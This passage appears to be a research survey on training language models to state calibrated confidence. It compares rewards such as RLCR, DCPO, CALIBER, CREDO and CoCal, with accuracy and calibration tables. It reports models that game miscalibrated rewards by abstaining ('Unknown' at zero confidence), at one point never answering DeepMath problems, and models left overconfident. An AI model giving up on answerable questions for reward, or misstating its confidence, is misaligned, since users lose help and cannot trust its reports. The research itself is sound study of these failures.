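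RLCR only just meets the third condition, because right and wrong answers both earn zero reward at zero confidence. If a developer doubles the squared-error penalty, a right answer given with near-zero confidence earns about −1, while a wrong one earns about 0. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right then has an expected reward of p(2p − 1), which is negative when p is below 0.5, so it does better by giving up on those questions.

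Tan and colleagues used these rewards to train Qwen2.5 3B on a version of HotpotQA with some of the source texts removed. The table shows the model's accuracy by difficulty.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the squared error | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

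The two rewards that break the third condition lowered accuracy, and the proportional loss was greatest on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some responses were "Unknown" with zero confidence. With no reward for correctness, accuracy fell to almost zero on every dataset.

A model does not always learn to give up for a higher reward. Doubling the squared-error penalty had almost no effect on accuracy on one set of mathematics problems but reduced it to zero on another, DeepMath-103K. Scaling the logarithmic score down to about a fifth of its size also prevented the problem in practice, because giving up then earns a higher reward than trying only when the chance of being right is below about 1 in 75.

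Meeting the conditions does not guarantee that training works well either. A model trained with the Brier-log hybrid, a reward that meets all three, reached only 33% on the easy questions in DeepMath-103K, compared with 53% for a model rewarded for correctness alone. The theory describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach.

### Rewards that push confidence up or down

Rewards that favour honest confidence can still penalise mistakes differently. The next table shows the expected loss when an answer has a 50% chance of being right but the model reports a confidence of 0.7 or 0.3. The figures come from the published reward formulas.

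| Reward | Loss from reporting 0.7 | Loss from reporting 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.022 | 0.032 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.055 | 0.032 |

A perfectly trained model would report 0.5 under any of the last three rewards. A model that still makes mistakes should lean towards the kind that the reward penalizes less, which is reporting too much confidence under Overconfidence-4 and too little under the Brier-log hybrid.

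Tan and colleagues compared eight rewards along this range, using three small models and four datasets, though they did not train every model on every dataset. Rewards nearer the overconfident end tended to produce more overconfident models, and rewarding only correctness produced the most overconfident ones. The exception was Qwen3 4B on DeepMath-103K, where many responses did not follow the required format. The pattern is relative, so a reward that is lenient towards overconfidence does not necessarily produce an overconfident model.

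These experiments strengthen the case that rewards affect stated confidence, because each comparison used the same starting model, data and training algorithm. They do not show that rewarding correctness creates overconfidence. A correctness reward does not depend on the confidence the model states, so the model may have kept the overconfidence it started with.

Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) provide a more direct test in *CALIBER*, because they had already taught their starting models to state a confidence. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with a reward for correctness alone. Its ECE on mathematics barely changed, but its ECE on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, rose from 0.42 to 0.61. Accuracy on GPQA rose from 36% to 39%. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, these figures imply that its mean confidence rose from about 78%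 to almost 100%. So rewarding correctness raised stated confidence on unfamiliar questions, but the model was already badly overconfident before that training.

Training without a reward can have a similar effect. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on school science questions with ordinary supervised learning. The model's calibration error was lowest early in training and rose later, while accuracy improved only a little. To counter this, they penalize the model for moving away from the predictions of its better-calibrated early version.

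### Separating the answer from the confidence

RLCR gives one reward to the whole response, so a poor confidence estimate can lower the reward for good reasoning. Ma and colleagues argued in March 2026 that improving accuracy and improving calibration can require opposite changes to the network. In most overconfident models, right answers have higher confidence than wrong ones. Training that makes right answers more common therefore tends to raise average confidence, while better calibration requires lowering it.

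Decoupled Calibration Policy Optimization (DCPO) scores the two parts of a response separately. It rewards the reasoning and answer only for correctness. It rewards the confidence number for being close to a target that combines whether this answer was right with the share of sampled answers to the same problem that were right. The share depends less on luck than a single outcome does.

DCPO measures how close the model's stated confidence is to its target by the absolute difference, which Tan and colleagues point out is not a proper scoring rule. Suppose the model solves a problem 70% of the time, cannot tell which of its answers are right, and the two parts of the target have equal weight. The target is then 0.85 after a right answer and 0.35 after a wrong one. Reporting 0.85 minimises the average absolute difference because right answers are more common, although the true chance of being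 right is 0.7. Reporting 0.7 would minimise the average squared difference.

Ma and colleagues nevertheless found good calibration in practice. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B trained with DCPO was right 60.8% of the time with an ECE of 0.128. Ordinary correctness training gave 60.4% accuracy, and its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.372. Removing only the separation from DCPO lowered accuracy to 57.3% and raised ECE to 0.258. On three code generation tests, DCPO matched ordinary training in accuracy and reduced the average ECE from 0.287 to 0.175.

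In CALIBER, Finlay and colleagues have the model state its confidence twice, before it reasons and after it answers. The first estimate can reflect only the question, so they score it against the share of sampled answers that were right. They score the second against whether the particular answer was right. Both scores use the squared difference, and the model is also rewarded for correct answers.

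The trial compared CALIBER with RLCR and a simplified version of DCPO that uses the squared difference and a single reward for the whole response. All the training data was mathematics. Each table cell gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for a 7-billion-parameter model, then for a 30-billion-parameter model.

| Reward | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.211, 0.162 | 0.609, 0.400 | 0.317, 0.418 |
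| RLCR | 0.092, 0.029 | 0.149, 0.130 | 0.161, 0.144 |
| Simplified DCPO | 0.059, 0.027 | 0.127, 0.100 | 0.141, 0.119 |
| CALIBER | 0.028, 0.022 | 0.093, 0.025 | 0.082, 0.111 |

CALIBER had the lowest error in every column. Its accuracy on mathematics was 0.9 points below that of correctness-only training in the smaller model and 1.6 points below in the larger one. The mathematics figures are probably a little too good for all the methods, because the researchers used the same test questions to choose which saved version of each model to report. They did not use GPQA or TriviaQA to make this choice.

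The reason CALIBER works is less clear. When the researchers swapped the two targets, calibration on unfamiliar questions got worse in both models, but the swapped version also had a different warm-up. CALIBER's warm-up, which lasts 400 of the 500 steps in the smaller model, trains only the early confidence estimate, because that estimate otherwise collapses to a handful of values. The swapped version's warm-up also rewarded correctness. Reasoning also changed confidence only modestly. On unfamiliar questions, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 5 points when its answer was right and fell by 4 when it was wrong.

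Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, object to having the model write its confidence as text. If an answer has a 70% chance of being correct, a model that writes 0.6 half the time and 0.8 the other half is right on average, but the variation adds 0.01 to its expected squared error. They also found that trained models used only a few distinct numbers, so right and wrong answers often received the same confidence.

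Their method, CREDO, reserves two tokens that stand for high and low confidence. After the model has answered, the system reads the probabilities of these two tokens and calculates

confidence = P(high) / [P(high) + P(low)]

This value can fall anywhere between 0 and 1, involves no random choice, and is a smooth function of the network's weights, so training can reduce the squared error directly, as in ordinary supervised learning. Rewarding a written number gives much noisier guidance, because the model has to try different numbers to find which ones score well. CREDO also gives more weight to surprising results, such as a confident mistake, when it trains the model to answer. Fan and colleagues report that CREDO had the best accuracy and calibration of the methods they compared, in both mathematics and code, but these gains are not evidence about its performance on rare facts.

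CoCal separates answering from estimating confidence more fully than the other methods do. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2026) train the language model for correctness alone and train a small second network to estimate confidence. The second network reads the model's last-layer activations and learns from the right and wrong answers that the model produced throughout its training. Early answers are useful because they include mistakes that become rare later.

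On five sets of mathematics problems, CoCal had an ECE of 0.096, compared with 0.105 for RLCR and 0.139 for DCPO. It adds about 0.2 milliseconds to a response that takes 372 milliseconds to generate. Ni and colleagues report that its advantage was larger on factual questions, including PopQA, than on mathematics. Its main drawbacks are that it needs access to the model's activations and doesn't correct the confidence expressed in the model's output, so a user who reads only the answer would see the same assured wording as before.

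### How much accuracy the rewards cost

CoCal does not reduce accuracy, because by design it does not change how the language model trains. Estimates of how RLCR and DCPO affect accuracy vary widely. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the type of question used in training, relative to a model trained only for correctness.

| Study and test | RLCR | DCPO |
|---|---|---|
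| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | −0.9 | not tested |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | −0.2 | not tested |
| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics, 7B | −0.3 | 0.0 (simplified) |
| Finlay and colleagues, mathematics, 30B | −0.7 | −1.6 (simplified) |
| Ma and colleagues, mathematics | −3.9 | +0.4 |
| Ni and colleagues, mathematics | −9.9 | −5.0 |

The last two studies both trained Qwen3-8B on the same problems and used five of the same benchmarks, yet their results for DCPO differ by more than 5 points. Each study found that its own method did best. Part of the difference may be chance, since two of the five benchmarks have only 30 problems each but count as much in the average as one with 500.

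The prompt also affects accuracy. In the study by Ma and colleagues, the correctness-only model scored 60.4% when it only had to answer, but 57.4% when it also had to state a confidence. RLCR scored only 0.9 points below the second figure. Asking for a confidence may therefore account for much of the loss in accuracy that the researchers attribute to the reward.

Accuracy can fall more on unfamiliar questions. The larger model tested by Finlay and colleagues scored 43% on GPQA with RLCR, 58% with CALIBER and 60% with correctness-only training. RLCR caused no such drop in their smaller model, so the drop may be specific to one training run.

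### Results on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is the hardest test of these methods on rare facts, because the models get nearly all of its questions wrong and cannot work out the answers by reasoning.

| Model and training data | Reward | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | Correctness only | 12.4% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HotpotQA | RLCR | 12.1% | 0.34 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | Correctness only | 15.2% | 0.84 | 0.53 |
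| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | RLCR | 12.0% | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| CALIBER study, 7B, mathematics | Correctness only | 4.9% | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| CALIBER study, 7B, mathematics | RLCR | 4.9% | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| CALIBER study, 7B, mathematics | Simplified DCPO | 5.0% | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| CALIBER study, 7B, mathematics | CALIBER | 5.0% | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| CALIBER study, 30B, mathematics | Correctness only | 5.1% | 0.94 | 0.51 |
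| CALIBER study, 30B, mathematics | RLCR | 4.9% | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| CALIBER study, 30B, mathematics | Simplified DCPO | 4.8% | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| CALIBER study, 30B, mathematics | CALIBER | 4.9% | 0.40 | 0.67 |

Every calibration reward greatly reduced calibration error, but all of the models remained badly overconfident. Even in the best case, CALIBER's 7-billion-parameter model, only 5% of answers were right, while mean confidence was about 35%, assuming the model was overconfident at every confidence level. The training data probably matter as well. RLCR did better after training on HotpotQA than on mathematics. The text in HotpotQA often lacked the answer, so the model had practised recognising when it lacked a fact.

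A low ECE on SimpleQA can also mislead, because a model or classifier that gives low confidence to every answer will score well. Damani and colleagues trained a separate classifier to predict when the correctness-only HotpotQA model was right. Its ECE on SimpleQA was 0.06, far lower than RLCR's. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the model got 80% right but the classifier's ECE was 0.63, most of which must come from underconfidence. The classifier seems to have given low confidence to unfamiliar questions of both kinds, whether or not the model could answer them. Its AUROC on SimpleQA was 0.60, the same as RLCR's.

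### Training to abstain

A developer can also reward abstention directly. Damani and colleagues tested a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for "I don't know", which is equivalent to a confidence target of 0.5. They then told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its ECE on HotpotQA was 0.31, only slightly better than the 0.37 for correctness-only training. The small difference is unsurprising because the reward teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below one half. Because the test ruled out abstention, it does not show how often the model would have abstained or whether it would have abstained on the right questions.

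Rewarding abstention during training can also stop a model from learning to solve problems it usually gets wrong. Suppose a model solves a type of problem 10% of the time and could eventually learn to solve it 80% of the time. If training rewards only correct answers, it reinforces the occasional success. But if a correct answer scores 1 point and abstaining scores 0.5, an attempt scores only 0.1 on average, so the model soon learns to abstain and produces no more successes to learn from. Damani and colleagues therefore recommend rewarding abstention mainly when the aim is to teach abstention rather than to improve accuracy.

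In experiments by Tan and colleagues, one model clearly gave up too often. Under the doubled squared-error penalty, the best policy is to give up only on questions with less than a 50% chance of success. On DeepMath-103K, the model stopped giving right answers altogether, although correctness-only training reached an average of 53% on the easy questions. Some of those questions must therefore have had a better than even chance of success, and the model would have received more reward by answering them.

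If a model states calibrated confidence, developers do not have to choose a target before training. An application can use the same model with a threshold of 0.5 for casual questions and 0.9 for medical ones. But its abstentions will be only as good as the confidence values. CALIBER's AUROC of 0.67 on SimpleQA means that many wrong answers still have higher confidence than right ones.

Tan and colleagues also raise the unsettled question of what a model should do when it lacks the information to answer. It could reply "not enough information" with 100% confidence, or give its best guess with almost no confidence. If the grader counts every abstention as wrong, the model learns to attach low confidence even to reasonable refusals.

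Some of this research comes from companies that build language models. Cohere Labs developed CALIBER and tested it on two of Cohere's model architectures, and several of CREDO's developers work in Alibaba's Qwen unit. This shows commercial interest, but it does not establish that either company used the same reward in a released product. Changes in a released model's behaviour cannot establish this either, because a calibration reward, examples of refusals in instruction tuning, or a hidden instruction in the prompt could each make a new version abstain more often.
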